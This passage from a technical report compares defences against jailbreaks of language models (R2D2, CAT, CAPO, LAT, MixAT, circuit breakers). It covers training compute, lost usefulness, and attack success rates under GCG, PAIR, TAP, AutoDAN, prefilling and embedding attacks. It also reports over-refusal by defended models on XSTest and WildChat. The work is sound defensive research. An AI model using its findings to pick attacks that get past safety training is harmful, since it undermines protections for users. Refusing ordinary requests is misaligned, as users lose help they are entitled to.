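$$\frac{165{,}632{,}000}{552{,}960} \approx 299.5$$

The ratio to CAT's total of 234,000 would be 708, so the headline uses the smaller of the two.

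The totals don't follow from the other rows of the table that contains them. For R2D2, the table lists 2,570 passes per attack, 2,000 updates and a batch of 256, which multiply to 1.3 billion, eight times the printed total. For CAPO, the same multiplication gives 460,800, which is too low. The printed totals follow formulas in the appendix, which count the attack only for harmful prompts and add the passes needed for the losses:

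- **R2D2.** Attacking 32 prompts takes 82,240 passes per update and the losses take 576, or 82,816 in all. Over 2,000 updates that makes 165.6 million.
- **CAT.** Attacking 8 prompts takes 160 passes and the losses take 140, so 780 updates need 234,000.
- **CAPO.** Attacking 64 prompts takes 1,280 passes and the losses take 256, so 360 updates need 552,960.

These sums are correct apart from two small omissions. The CAT formula uses 54 ordinary conversations per batch instead of 56, which changes the total by 1.3%. The CAPO formula leaves out the original model's passes, which are also required to compute its loss. Including them would lower the ratio to about 277, though a developer can compute them once and store them.

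The assumed length of R2D2's training matters far more. Mazeika and colleagues report 500 updates with 8 attacked prompts each, while the formula uses 2,000 updates with 32. The table shows how each assumption changes the ratio.

| Assumption about R2D2 | Passes | Ratio to CAPO | Ratio to CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 updates, 32 prompts | 165.6 million | 300 | 708 |
| 500 updates, 32 prompts | 41.4 million | 75 | 177 |
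| 500 updates, 8 prompts | 10.5 million | 19 | 45 |

The reported running time fits the shorter schedule of 500 updates better than the longer one of 2,000. Xhonneux and colleagues measured 1,568 seconds for one R2D2 update on one A100. At that speed, 2,000 updates would take 871 A100-hours, nearly seven times the reported 128, while 500 updates would take 218, less than twice the reported time. The most likely pass ratio is therefore about 75, or lower if each update attacked fewer than 32 prompts.

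The related claim that one R2D2 attack takes 128.5 times as much compute as one CAT attack is arithmetically correct (2,570 / 20 = 128.5), but it compares all ten embedding steps of CAT's attack with only five steps of a GCG search that normally takes hundreds. Running a full GCG search for every training prompt would make the gap much larger.

### Why passes and hours disagree

Pass counts and wall-clock time rank the methods differently because passes don't all take the same time. The RR row below assumes 16 examples from each training set, two forward passes per example and one backward pass.

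| Method | Passes per update | Seconds per update | Milliseconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 82,816 | 1,568 | 19 |
| CAT | 300 | 3.2 | 11 |
| CAPO | 1,536 | 3.2 | 2 |
| RR | 96 | 8 | 83 |

By this count, RR needs about 14,400 passes in total, 38 times fewer than CAPO, but the two methods have the same published training time.

Text length accounts for much of the difference. A pass over 256 tokens takes roughly twice as long as one over 128. Xhonneux and colleagues truncate texts at 256 tokens for CAT and 128 for CAPO. Seven-eighths of a CAT batch is ordinary conversations, many of which probably reach the limit, while a harmful request with its short target answer may be only about 40 tokens long. On those assumptions, a CAT update processes about 36,000 tokens and a CAPO update about 61,000, so the fivefold gap in passes shrinks to a 1.7-fold gap in tokens. RR's texts include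 full harmful answers and whole conversations, so each pass covers more tokens.

The comparison also depends on the kind of pass, because a backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward pass. More than 99% of R2D2's passes are forward passes, because GCG mostly tests candidate suffixes, while half of CAPO's are backward passes. Counting each backward pass as two forward passes reduces the ratio from 299 to about 200.

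Batch size and numerical precision also affect speed. A processor handles many short texts at once more efficiently than a few long ones, up to the limit of its memory. CAT and CAPO use 4-bit precision, which usually slows each pass because the processor has to unpack the weights before using them. Pass counts are therefore useful for comparing two settings of one method on one machine. To compare methods, a developer should time 20 updates of each on the machine that will do the training.

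### LAT, MixAT and larger models

*MIXAT* is the most useful source on how cost grows with model size, because it trained the same methods on models from 7 to 32 billion parameters. Its prices work out to $1.50 per A100-hour and $5 per H200-hour. The table gives the cost of each run in dollars. The two smaller CAT runs used A100s, and the rest used H200s.

| Model | CAT | LAT | MixAT | MixAT with GCG suffixes |
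|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 20.0 | 8.3 | 10.6 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.3 | 7.1 | 8.3 | 64.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 56.7 | 11.3 | 30.2 | 242.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 113.3 | not trained | 52.7 | not trained |

A 32B model is 4.6 times the size of a 7B model, and a MixAT run on it costs 5 times as much. That is close to proportional, as *MIXAT* concludes, but the increases between individual models are uneven. Llama 3 cost less than Zephyr on an H200 but about twice as much on A100s, where it needed three cards instead of two. A model that just exceeds the memory of one card can therefore cost much more than expected for its size, and renting a larger card may be cheaper.

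LAT is cheap mainly because it used only 100 updates, compared with 300 for MixAT and 760 for CAT. Each LAT update on Zephyr took 60 seconds on an H200, compared with 25 seconds for MixAT, so LAT would soon lose its price advantage if a developer had to train for longer, for example to make the model more robust.

If the 29.6% saving that He and colleagues achieved on classifiers carried over in full to a chat model and to clock time, it would cut a LAT run on Zephyr by about half an hour, or $2.50. A developer with a small model has little reason to accept weaker protection for that saving. It could matter for larger models, or for someone searching over hundreds of settings.

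The size of the largest model trained varies widely by method. R2D2 has a published 7B model. Zhang and colleagues ran CAPO on 7B models, and *MIXAT* took LAT to 14B and both CAT and MixAT to 32B. The largest model in the original RR paper has 8 billion parameters, though RepBend, which also trains on hidden states, reached 14B. Xhonneux and colleagues leave models of 70B and above to future work because they lacked the compute. Scaling the training cost in proportion to model size gives about $115 for a 70B model with MixAT and about $250 with CAT. Memory is the harder problem, because MixAT used 198 GB for the 32B model, which implies more than 400 GB at 70B.

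### When testing costs more than training

After training, a developer has to run full GCG attacks to measure how well the model resists adversarial suffixes. At the 20 minutes per attack that Mazeika and colleagues give, 100 attacks take 33 A100-hours, as much compute as 100 RR runs or two and a half CAT runs.

Twenty minutes per attack may be too low. *MIXAT* estimates six days on one A100 for 240 attacks, or 36 minutes each, and its larger test omits GCG for that reason. The table uses both figures. The second column shows how high the true success rate could still be, at 95% confidence, if every attack in the test failed.

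| Requests attacked | Highest true rate if none succeed | A100-hours at 20 minutes | A100-hours at 36 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 13 | 24 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 33 | 60 |
| 240 | 1.2% | 80 | 144 |

Ruling out a success rate above 1% takes about 300 attacks, or 100 to 180 A100-hours, as much as training an R2D2 model. Results varied widely between repeated attacks on the same CAT model, which is a good reason to repeat the test with new random seeds, though doing so multiplies the compute. Compute should also rise with model size. If the time per attack grows in proportion to model size, 100 attacks on a 32B model take about 150 A100-hours, or $230, more than four times the cost of training that model with MixAT.

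The next table gives the total compute for a 7B model in A100-hours, assuming ten training runs to find good settings and 20 minutes per GCG attack. In the middle column, the developer screens the ten models with tests that take almost no compute, then runs 100 GCG attacks on the best one. In the last column, the developer also runs 40 GCG attacks on each of the ten models.

| Method | One training run | Ten runs, GCG on the best model | Ten runs, GCG on every model |
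|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 0.33 | 37 | 170 |
| CAPO, published estimate | 0.32 | 37 | 170 |
| LAT | 6.4 | 97 | 231 |
| MixAT | 8.0 | 113 | 247 |
| CAT, measured | 13.3 | 167 | 300 |
| R2D2 | 128 | 1,313 | 1,447 |

Training R2D2 takes 384 times as much compute as training RR. The ratio falls to 36 when testing is included, and to 8.5 if every model is tested with GCG. In that last case, training makes up only 2% of RR's total compute, so better screening would save far more than faster training.

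Some screening takes very little compute. The embedding attack takes seconds per request, and its loss tracked the GCG loss in the experiments of Xhonneux and colleagues. Developers can also reuse suffixes from another model, though *MIXAT* found that reused attacks usually succeed less often than attacks built for the model under test. Developers can use either method to reject a weak model early, but they still need the final GCG test.

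Published research also used more compute than the training times suggest. Xhonneux and colleagues report at least 1,904 GPU-hours for all their experiments, on a mixture of A100s and older V100s. That is enough for more than 2,700 CAT runs at 0.69 hours each, but they report a few dozen trained models at most. The search for RepBend's settings took 960 GPU-hours on L40S processors. A developer who reuses published settings avoids much of this compute, but a new base model often requires repeating some of the search.

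At $1.50 per A100-hour, ten R2D2 runs cost about $1,900 and ten RR runs cost $5. For a company, these sums are small compared with the salary of the person running the experiments. The difference matters more to a student or a volunteer group, and to anyone training a much larger model.

### Usefulness as part of the price

A model that resists attacks by refusing ordinary requests is less useful to its users. The conversation benchmark MT-Bench is the most widely reported measure of usefulness, but its scores vary greatly between papers. Undefended Zephyr 7B scored 7.28 out of 10 in tests by Xhonneux and colleagues and 6.14 in *MIXAT*. That gap is larger than most of the losses that defences cause, so a defence's effect can only be judged by the change in score within one paper.

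Even the measured changes in score can conflict between papers. Xhonneux and colleagues found that CAT lowered Zephyr's score by 1.8 points and R2D2 lowered it by 1.5. *MIXAT* reports the opposite order, with a loss of 0.6 for the released CAT model and 1.1 for R2D2. These results support only the conclusion that both methods noticeably reduce conversational quality. On the other models that Xhonneux and colleagues tested, CAT's loss ranged from 0.2 points on Llama 2 to 1.1 on Gemma 2B.

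The table gives *MIXAT*'s results for models before and after training. Each cell shows the MT-Bench score out of 10, then the percentage of XSTest prompts answered.

| Model | Before training | CAT | LAT | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 6.1 / 99 | 5.4 / 50 | 6.2 / 93 | 5.4 / 74 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.3 / 98 | 6.6 / 48 | 7.2 / 84 | 5.6 / 40 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 8.5 / 99 | 7.2 / 52 | 8.3 / 79 | 6.2 / 40 |
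| Qwen 2.5 32B | 8.5 / 99 | 7.2 / 42 | not trained | 7.0 / 47 |

MixAT seems to degrade the better models much more. Zephyr lost 0.7 points of conversation quality and a quarter of its XSTest answers, while Llama 3 and Qwen 14B lost about two points and more than half of their answers. Most of the design choices in *MIXAT* were made on Zephyr, so the settings may suit that model best. A developer with a newer base model would probably need to tune them again.

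The utility data probably causes some of the loss. Training only on rewritten prompts, with no changes to the embeddings, also lowered MT-Bench scores, from 7.3 to 5.9 on Llama 3 and from 8.5 to 7.2 on both Qwen models. Those runs still fine-tuned the model on ordinary conversations written by other systems, which makes the model worse if those answers are worse than its own. The LAT version in the table penalises drift from the original model's outputs, and it lost the least. A developer using CAT or MixAT could have the original model write the answers in the utility data, which would take little compute. These experiments don't test that fix.

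The models retrained with LAT kept their scores on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, but did much worse on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The one based on Zephyr fell from 81% to 50% on ARC-Easy, and the one based on Llama 3 fell from 79% to 58%. CAT showed the reverse pattern.

R2D2 did badly on almost every measure of unnecessary refusal. *MIXAT* found that it answered 34% of XSTest and 30% of the 40 harmless commands, fewer than Xhonneux and colleagues counted by hand. R2D2's MMLU score fell from 56 to 48 when the test used the chat template, while Zephyr's stayed at about 56. Apart from the CAT version of Zephyr, the models trained with continuous methods refused very few of the 5,700 exam questions in chat mode. The CAT versions of Mistral and Phi-3-Mini refused 20 each, and the CAPO version of Phi-3-Mini refused 2.

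RR has the best usefulness figures, but its developers measured most of them. Zou and colleagues report that the MT-Bench score fell from 7.60 to 7.53 on Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 on Llama 3. The average over six exam-style benchmarks stayed at 65.4 on Mistral and fell by half a point on Llama 3. *MIXAT* leaves RR out of its main comparison, so no table compares RR with CAT, LAT and MixAT under the same conditions.

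Refusals of real user requests are a more direct measure of what users lose. RR raised Llama 3's refusal rate on WildChat by 4 percentage points, so a service that handles a million such requests a day would refuse about 40,000 more. Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model from Anthropic, refused 20.6% in the same test, more than Llama 3 with RR.

RR's larger losses were on harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks, and they probably depend on the retain set. A run takes 20 minutes, so a developer can try several retain sets.

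The usefulness requirement affects the compute needed through $k$. Suppose a developer requires a model to answer at least 80% of XSTest. Only one of the three MixAT runs on Zephyr with different random seeds would pass. If a third of runs pass, the developer needs three on average, which raises the compute for one acceptable model from 8 to 24 A100-hours, excluding testing. On Llama 3 and Qwen 14B, the published MixAT runs fell so far short of 80% that repeating them with new seeds is unlikely to help.

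Scaling the LoRA adapter after training can reduce the number of runs. If a model just misses the usefulness bar, its developer can lower the scaling constant from 1 towards 0.5 and test again before retraining. This is worth trying because the MixAT adapter kept good robustness between 0.5 and 1.

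## Testing on attack families left out of training

A low attack success rate (ASR) against the training attack suggests that training worked, but an attacker can choose a different attack, so it is more useful to test on attack families left out of training. Most of the evidence comes from two published tables. Zou and colleagues compare R2D2 and RR on Mistral 7B. *MIXAT* compares R2D2, CAT, LAT and MixAT on Zephyr 7B but doesn't test RR. R2D2 is the only defended model in both tables.

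### Sorting the attacks and running the test

An attack can be seen for one method and unseen for another, as GCG is for R2D2 and CAT.

| Method | Attack families used in training |
|---|---|
| R2D2 | Optimised suffixes |
| CAT, CAPO | Changes to embeddings |
| LAT | Changes to hidden states, sometimes also to embeddings |
| MixAT | Rewritten prompts, changes to embeddings |
| RR | None |

MixAT trains on PAP prompts, so PAIR and TAP are new attacks from a family already in its training. RR trains on harmful answers but not on attacks. A prefilled answer puts the model in the middle of such text, so prefilling is closer to RR's training than the word "unseen" suggests. AutoDAN starts from human-written jailbreaks and improves them with an automated search, so it belongs partly to two families. The cautious choice is to count it as seen if a method trained on either one.

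The test itself has five steps:

1. Choose at least one strong attack from every family, and include the plain request with no attack.
2. Run each attack afresh against every model with the same settings, including the undefended model that training started from.
3. Save all the attack prompts and try each one on the other models too.
4. Use one judge, one answer length, one chat template and one numerical precision throughout.
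5. Report every attack, then the mean within each family, then the at-least-one ASR.

Attack results on the undefended model show how strong the attacks were, which matters a great deal when comparing papers. Step 3 takes almost no compute and identifies attacks that failed only because the search went badly.

### R2D2 and RR on Mistral 7B

The table shows the results of Zou and colleagues, in percent. The undefended model is the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B.

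| Attack | Undefended | R2D2 | RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| Human-written prompts | 77.4 | 14.2 | 6.8 |
| AutoDAN | 93.4 | 21.1 | 0.0 |
| TAP, with prompts built on another model | 85.8 | 68.7 | 17.5 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 |
| Translation | 34.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 |
| Prefilled answer | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 |
| Changes to input embeddings | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 |
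| Changes to hidden states | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 |
| **Mean of the five unseen text attacks** | 72.0 | 33.7 | 11.0 |
| **Mean of the last three attacks** | 86.9 | 41.3 | 8.9 |

The five unseen text attacks are the human-written prompts, AutoDAN, TAP, PAIR and translation. The attacks in the last three rows manipulate the model's internals or its answer. R2D2 does better than RR only on GCG and translation.

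R2D2's lead over RR on GCG is small. The percentages move in steps of about 0.4 points, which suggests a test of about 240 requests, with roughly 19 harmful answers from R2D2 and 27 from RR. Two equally robust models would differ by at least that much about one time in five. RR came close to R2D2 without training on adversarial suffixes, the only attack R2D2 trained on.

R2D2's lead over RR on translated requests is also weaker than it looks. Undefended Mistral complied with 57.8% of the English requests and 34.1% of the translated ones. A model that handles a language poorly will also fail to give a harmful answer in it, so low rates on these requests are not clear evidence of a working defence. Three-quarters of the gap between R2D2 and RR comes from Thai, where R2D2 gave harmful answers to 1.7% of requests and RR to 12.8%. RR did slightly better in Italian and Zulu.

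Prefilling attacks succeed almost ten times as often against R2D2 as against RR. R2D2 learned to refuse at the start of its answer, and a prefilled opening skips that point. This test used generic openings that only restated the request, and Zou and colleagues note that openings written for each request can work better.

R2D2 and RR started from different versions of Mistral, so the "undefended" column is the right baseline for RR but not for R2D2, for which the closest undefended model is Zephyr. Both baselines were easy to attack, so the difference in starting models probably doesn't explain a tenfold gap, though it could well explain a gap of three points in either direction.

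Zou and colleagues did not compare RR with an adversarially trained model for Llama 3 8B. Undefended Llama 3 resisted most text attacks, with attack success rates below 20% for all except GCG (44.5%). RR cut the GCG rate to 2.5%. The largest drops were for the prefilling, input-embedding and representation-engineering attacks, whose success rates fell from 80–91% to 3–10%.

### HarmBench's own results for R2D2

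The results of Mazeika and colleagues already showed that R2D2 protects unevenly against different attacks. It did badly against Stochastic Few-Shot, for example, in which a language model writes new test prompts from examples of earlier ones. The table sorts the results by the relative reduction in attack success rate (ASR) from Zephyr to R2D2. The ASRs are percentages of all text requests in the HarmBench test set.

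| Attack | Zephyr | R2D2 | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven searches over tokens, including GCG (mean) | 62.7 | 2.8 | 96% |
| Zero-shot prompts from a language model | 61.2 | 7.1 | 88% |
| Human-written prompts | 66.5 | 13.7 | 79% |
| AutoDAN | 75.6 | 17.2 | 77% |
| Stochastic Few-Shot | 63.7 | 43.1 | 32% |
| PAP | 32.4 | 24.8 | 23% |
| TAP, with prompts built on another model | 70.2 | 54.9 | 22% |
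| PAIR | 59.1 | 47.8 | 19% |
| TAP | 67.8 | 61.9 | 9% |

Training on GCG gave nearly complete protection against other token searches, even those that use a different algorithm. It also helped a good deal against human-written prompts, which look nothing like GCG suffixes. The protection almost disappeared when a language model reworded each request in fluent prose, and the four standard attacks of that kind are at the bottom of the table.

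An average over attacks can mislead when many of the attacks are similar. R2D2 had the third-lowest average ASR of the models Mazeika and colleagues tested. But seven of their sixteen text settings are token searches, so the family R2D2 trained on makes up nearly half of the average. Over the eight attacks that are not token searches, R2D2's mean ASR is 33.8%. Averaging within each family first would prevent a method from scoring well just because the benchmark includes many attacks similar to the one it trained on.

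### Adversarially trained models on Zephyr 7B

*MIXAT* ran the same attacks on each of its models, with 40 HarmBench requests per attack. The table gives the attack success rates (ASRs) in percent. The two LAT models differ in how they preserve usefulness, and "PAP only" is a model trained on rewritten prompts without changes to the embeddings.

| Model | None | PAP | TAP | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human-written | GCG | At least one |
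|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85 | 87.5 | 85 | 97.5 | 90 | 100 | 85 | 100 |
| R2D2 | 7.5 | 65 | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 45 | 0 | 77.5 |
| CAT, released | 2.5 | 40 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 70 |
| LAT KL | 10 | 62.5 | 85 | 85 | 37.5 | 80 | 45 | 97.5 |
| LAT SFT | 5 | 30 | 30 | 27.5 | 2.5 | 15 | 20 | 52.5 |
| PAP only | 17.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 2.5 | 57.5 | 55 | 77.5 |
| MixAT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 12.5 | 15 |
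| MixAT with GCG | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

Each method that trained on a single kind of attack left the model vulnerable to another kind. The PAP-only model resisted rewritten prompts but remained open to suffixes and human-written jailbreaks. CAT, which trained on embedding changes, also protected against suffixes, AutoDAN and human-written prompts, but rewritten prompts still succeeded about 40% of the time, which is consistent with the small radius of its perturbations.

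Xhonneux and colleagues found the same gap in other models. After CAT, PAIR still had a high success rate on Phi-3-Mini and Mistral 7B. CAPO protected much better against PAIR, and their Phi-3-Mini model trained with CAPO resisted every GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR attack they tested.

MixAT has the lowest attack success rates, but the test includes fewer unseen attacks than it appears to. PAP, PAIR and TAP all rewrite the request, and MixAT's training included attacks from that family. The human-written prompts and GCG are the clearest unseen attacks, and they account for all of MixAT's remaining failures. Adding GCG suffixes to the training set removed most of these failures, but GCG was then no longer an unseen attack.

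*MIXAT* also includes two attacks from outside the main set. BEAST, a faster search over tokens, succeeded on 87.5% of requests against undefended Zephyr and on none against CAT or MixAT. I-FSJ, which fills the prompt with examples of compliant answers, succeeded on 94% against undefended Llama 3, on none against CAT and the released LAT model, and on 8% against MixAT. On this unseen family, MixAT did slightly worse than two methods it beats on the overall measure.

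MixAT's advantage holds on most other base models, with one clear exception. The table shows the at-least-one ASR, in percent, over the same set of attacks.

| Base model | Undefended | CAT | LAT | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 90 | 82.5 | 40 (released), 67.5 (retrained) | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 82.5 | not tested | 12.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 100 | 95 | not tested | 52.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 100 | 92.5 | 75 | 15 |
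| Qwen 2.5 32B | 100 | 82.5 | not tested | 7.5 |

Against Mistral 7B trained with MixAT, GCG still succeeded on 40% of requests, PAIR on 25% and TAP on 22.5%. Mistral's original safety training is weak, but Zephyr's is too, so developers can't assume that MixAT's protection will carry over to a new base model.

Training against one attack can also fail to protect against others in the same family. PAP, PAIR and TAP all rewrite the request, but the version of Qwen 2.5 32B trained only on PAP still gave harmful answers to 92.5% of requests under PAIR and 80% under TAP, almost the same rates as the undefended model.

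### What the at-least-one ASR measures

Let $s_{ja}$ be 1 if attack $a$ succeeds on request $j$ and 0 if it fails. For $M$ requests and a set of attacks $A$,

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{ALO}}=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\max_{a\in A}s_{ja}$$

The share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds can't be lower than the ASR of the best single attack or higher than the sum of all the ASRs. Where it falls between those limits depends on whether the attacks succeed on the same requests. For R2D2 on Zephyr, the share would be 87% if the seven attacks succeeded independently, but it is actually 77.5%. For the LAT SFT model, independence would give 78%, but the actual share is 52.5%. Some requests are evidently easier than others for several attacks at once.

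Zou and colleagues report only separate ASRs, but the limits allow a partial comparison of at-least-one ASRs across the plain request, AutoDAN, TAP, PAIR and GCG, each of which seems to use one prompt per request. For RR on Mistral, the at-least-one ASR lies between 23.3% (PAIR alone) and 56.9% (the sum). For R2D2 it is at least 68.7% (TAP alone), so RR does better on this measure however the successes overlap. RR's average of 9.8% still gives too favourable a picture, because an attacker who tries all five would succeed on at least 23.3% of requests and possibly on more than half.

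The at-least-one attack success rate also depends on the set of attacks, because adding an attack can raise the rate but never lower it. With only the plain request, PAP, TAP and PAIR, the rate for MixAT on Zephyr falls from 15% to 0%. R2D2's rate falls from 77.5% to 70%, so it no longer differs from CAT's.

An attacker is also more likely to succeed with repeated attempts. *MIXAT* sampled ten answers to each attack prompt from its Llama 3 model at several temperatures, which set how randomly tokens are chosen. As temperature rose, the average attack success rate hardly changed, but the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten increased. Most published tests use a single answer, generated by always taking the most probable token, so they understate the risk from an attacker who asks repeatedly.

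### One attack on R2D2, five different results

PAIR is the standard example of an attack that R2D2 defends against poorly, but its published success rates on R2D2 range from 7.5% to 87.5%. The table also includes results for the CAT version of Zephyr where the same source tested it.

| Source | Requests | PAIR on R2D2 | PAIR on CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | All HarmBench text test requests | 47.8% | not tested |
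| Zou and colleagues | About 240 HarmBench requests | 59.9% | not tested |
| Xhonneux and colleagues | First 40 HarmBench test requests | 40% | 10% |
| *MIXAT* | First 40 without copyright requests | 7.5% | 42.5% |
| *MIXAT* | 40 harmful requests from XSTest | 87.5% | 0% |

The top two rows agree when calculated over the same set of requests. On the test set, Mazeika and colleagues report PAIR rates of 57.2% on standard requests and 65.4% on contextual ones. HarmBench has twice as many standard requests as contextual ones, so the rate without copyright requests is (2 × 57.2 + 65.4) / 3 = 59.9%, which matches the figure Zou and colleagues report. The same calculation reproduces Zou and colleagues' GCG and AutoDAN results for R2D2 to one decimal place, so the two rows probably come from the same attack runs and count as one measurement.

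The same breakdown explains R2D2's 7.8% under GCG. None of the standard requests succeeded, while 23.5% of the contextual ones did.

Xhonneux and colleagues found that CAT resists PAIR better than R2D2 does, while *MIXAT* reports the opposite. Both tested 40 HarmBench requests, apparently on the same released models. Each difference would be significant at the 1% level in an ordinary test.

The CAT figures are easier to reconcile, because repeated PAIR runs against one CAT model in *MIXAT* ranged from 5% to 42.5%, which includes the other paper's 10%. The 7.5% for R2D2 looks like the result of a weak attack. *MIXAT* also tried its saved prompts on other models, and PAIR prompts written against a CAT model succeeded on 20% of requests against R2D2. TAP prompts written against undefended Zephyr reached 25% on R2D2, while those written against R2D2 itself reached only 15%. Prompts written against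 a model should work on it at least as well as prompts written against another model, so R2D2 is easier to break than the direct attacks on it suggest.

Results also differ because papers count successes differently. In *MIXAT*, PAP produces ten prompts per request, but every result is a multiple of 2.5%, as expected if each of the 40 requests counts once. *MIXAT* therefore probably counts a request as broken if any of its prompts works, whereas Mazeika and colleagues average over prompts. This would explain why PAP's success rate against undefended Zephyr is 87.5% in *MIXAT* and 32.4% in Mazeika and colleagues' paper, though the papers also use different requests and numbers of prompts.

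### How uncertain a test on 40 requests is

The table gives 95% confidence intervals (Wilson's method) for results on 40 requests.

| Harmful answers out of 40 | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5% | 3% to 20% |
| 6 | 15% | 7% to 29% |
| 16 | 40% | 26% to 55% |
| 28 | 70% | 55% to 82% |
| 31 | 77.5% | 62% to 88% |

The differences between MixAT (15%) and both CAT (70%) and R2D2 (77.5%) are much larger than this uncertainty. The difference between CAT and R2D2 is not, and neither is the gain from adding GCG to MixAT, which is three requests. Reliably telling a true rate of 15% from one of 7.5% takes about 275 requests per model, more than the 240 non-copyright requests in HarmBench's test set. Comparing two models request by request takes somewhat fewer, so papers should publish per-request results.

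These intervals only cover variation from the choice of requests. Some attacks are also random, because they sample tokens or query a language model. The at-least-one ASR for CAT had a standard deviation of 15 points over three attack runs on the same 40 requests. If the randomness were independent across requests, the standard deviation would be at most about 8 points. Three runs are too few to be sure, but whole runs seem to vary in strength. If so, adding requests will not remove the error, and a developer also has to repeat the attacks. MixAT's standard deviation was 2.5 points, so it makes no practical difference that *MIXAT* gives its at-least-one ASR as 12.5% in the text and 15% in a table.

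The larger test in *MIXAT* confirms the broad ranking but changes some of the rates. It used 240 requests instead of 40 and left out GCG and human-written prompts. CAT's at-least-one ASR was 56.2%, down from 70% on the smaller test, and its PAIR rate fell from 42.5% to 20.8%. MixAT's at-least-one ASR rose from zero to 6.7%, or 16 of 240 requests. Zero successes in 40 requests can't rule out a failure rate of that size.

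### Leaving out requests as well as attacks

The XSTest results show that the choice of requests matters as much as the choice of attacks. XSTest pairs harmless questions with harmful ones, and *MIXAT* attacked 40 of the harmful ones with PAP, TAP and PAIR. The table gives the at-least-one ASR, which is the percentage of requests that succeeded either as written or under at least one attack.

| Zephyr model | HarmBench requests | XSTest requests |
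|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100 | 95 |
| R2D2 | 70 | 95 |
| CAT, released | 70 | 35 |
| PAP only | 67.5 | 15 |
| MixAT | 0 | 0 |

On HarmBench, R2D2, CAT and PAP-only training look equally good. On XSTest, R2D2 is no better than no defence, while CAT and PAP-only training clearly help. Without an attack, R2D2 refused all 40 XSTest requests, so it recognised them as harmful, but under PAIR it gave harmful answers to 87.5% of them. R2D2, CAT and MixAT all trained on HarmBench-style requests, which may be why HarmBench overstates the robustness of some of them.

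RR doesn't train on attacks, so every attack is unseen, and leaving out kinds of harmful requests is the more demanding test. RR does depend on its examples of harmful text, and it may not work on kinds of harm that those examples don't cover. Zou and colleagues divided their training data into six categories of harm, trained one model on each, and attacked every model on all six. Each model did well on its own category. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, gave better protection in the other categories than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. A developer who uses RR should therefore hold back one or two categories of harm during training, test on them, and then add them for the final run.

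### RR beside the other methods

The two main tables don't compare RR with CAT, LAT and MixAT under one protocol. The 2025 results that do use one protocol mostly compare RR with related methods: RepBend, the triplet loss of Simko and colleagues, and RR combined with LAT.

Zou and colleagues also used a common protocol to compare RR, which changes the model's hidden states, with a detector that only reads them. They trained a small neural network on the same two datasets to detect harmful states, and stopped the answer whenever it flagged a token. They set its threshold so that it would refuse about as many harmless WildChat requests as RR. Matching refusal rates is good practice because a method can otherwise lower its ASR by refusing more. Over five settings, the average ASR on Mistral was 80.6% without a defence, 14.3% with the detector and 11.2% with RR. On Llama 3, the figures were 32.6%,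 6.8% and 3.1%. Much of the coverage therefore seems to come from monitoring the model's states throughout the answer, although the attacks did not target the detector.

Both papers tested the undefended Llama 3 8B, so their results can be roughly compared. In the table, the first baseline is for comparison with the RR column, and the second with the CAT, LAT and MixAT columns. All figures are percentages, and the LAT figures are for the released model.

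| Attack | Undefended, Zou and colleagues | RR | Undefended, *MIXAT* | CAT | LAT | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 | 1.2 | 25 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| GCG | 44.5 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 7.5 | 0 | 22.5 |
| PAIR | 18.7 | 7.5 | 67.5 | 70 | 20 | 2.5 |
| AutoDAN | 3.7 | 0 | 22.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Human-written prompts | 8.3 | 0 | 82.5 | 5 | 25 | 0 |

GCG is the only attack with similar baselines in both papers, so only its success rates can be compared directly. It rarely succeeded against RR, CAT or LAT, and succeeded more often against plain MixAT. None of the four methods trained on GCG, so this is a fair test of coverage and a good result for RR.

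The PAIR attack in *MIXAT* was much stronger, with a baseline more than three times as high. RR removed 60% of the weaker attack's successes. Against the stronger attack, the released LAT model removed 70%, MixAT removed 96%, and CAT removed none. This suggests that MixAT protects better than RR against rewritten prompts, as expected, since it was trained on them, but RR's reduction could be larger or smaller against a stronger attack. The large gap in the human-written row probably comes from the counting rule rather than the models. Unlike the other paper, *MIXAT* tested its models in 4-bit form, which slightly lowers ASRs.

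The RR, LAT and MixAT versions of Llama 3 8B are public, so the missing comparison only requires running the same attacks on all three, without training a new model. GCG would take up most of the compute, at 80 to 144 A100-hours per model for 240 requests. At $1.50 an hour, running it on all three would cost about $360 to $650.

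## Testing with attacks fitted to the defence and with changes to the weights

The success rates in the comparisons so far come mostly from attacks that researchers designed for other models and ran with standard settings. An attacker can also study a particular defence and adapt the attack to it. Several groups have done this since July 2024, mostly against the released RR models. Some of their results correct a figure for one method but don't show how it ranks against the alternatives, because nobody ran the new attack on those. Other results come from running the same test on several methods.

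### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates robustness

Standard attacks rely on assumptions about the target model. GCG, for example, relies on a model continuing a harmful answer once it has begun one. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where this fails on an ordinary model. A GCG suffix gave the compliant opening a probability above 60%, but the model finished the answer harmlessly.

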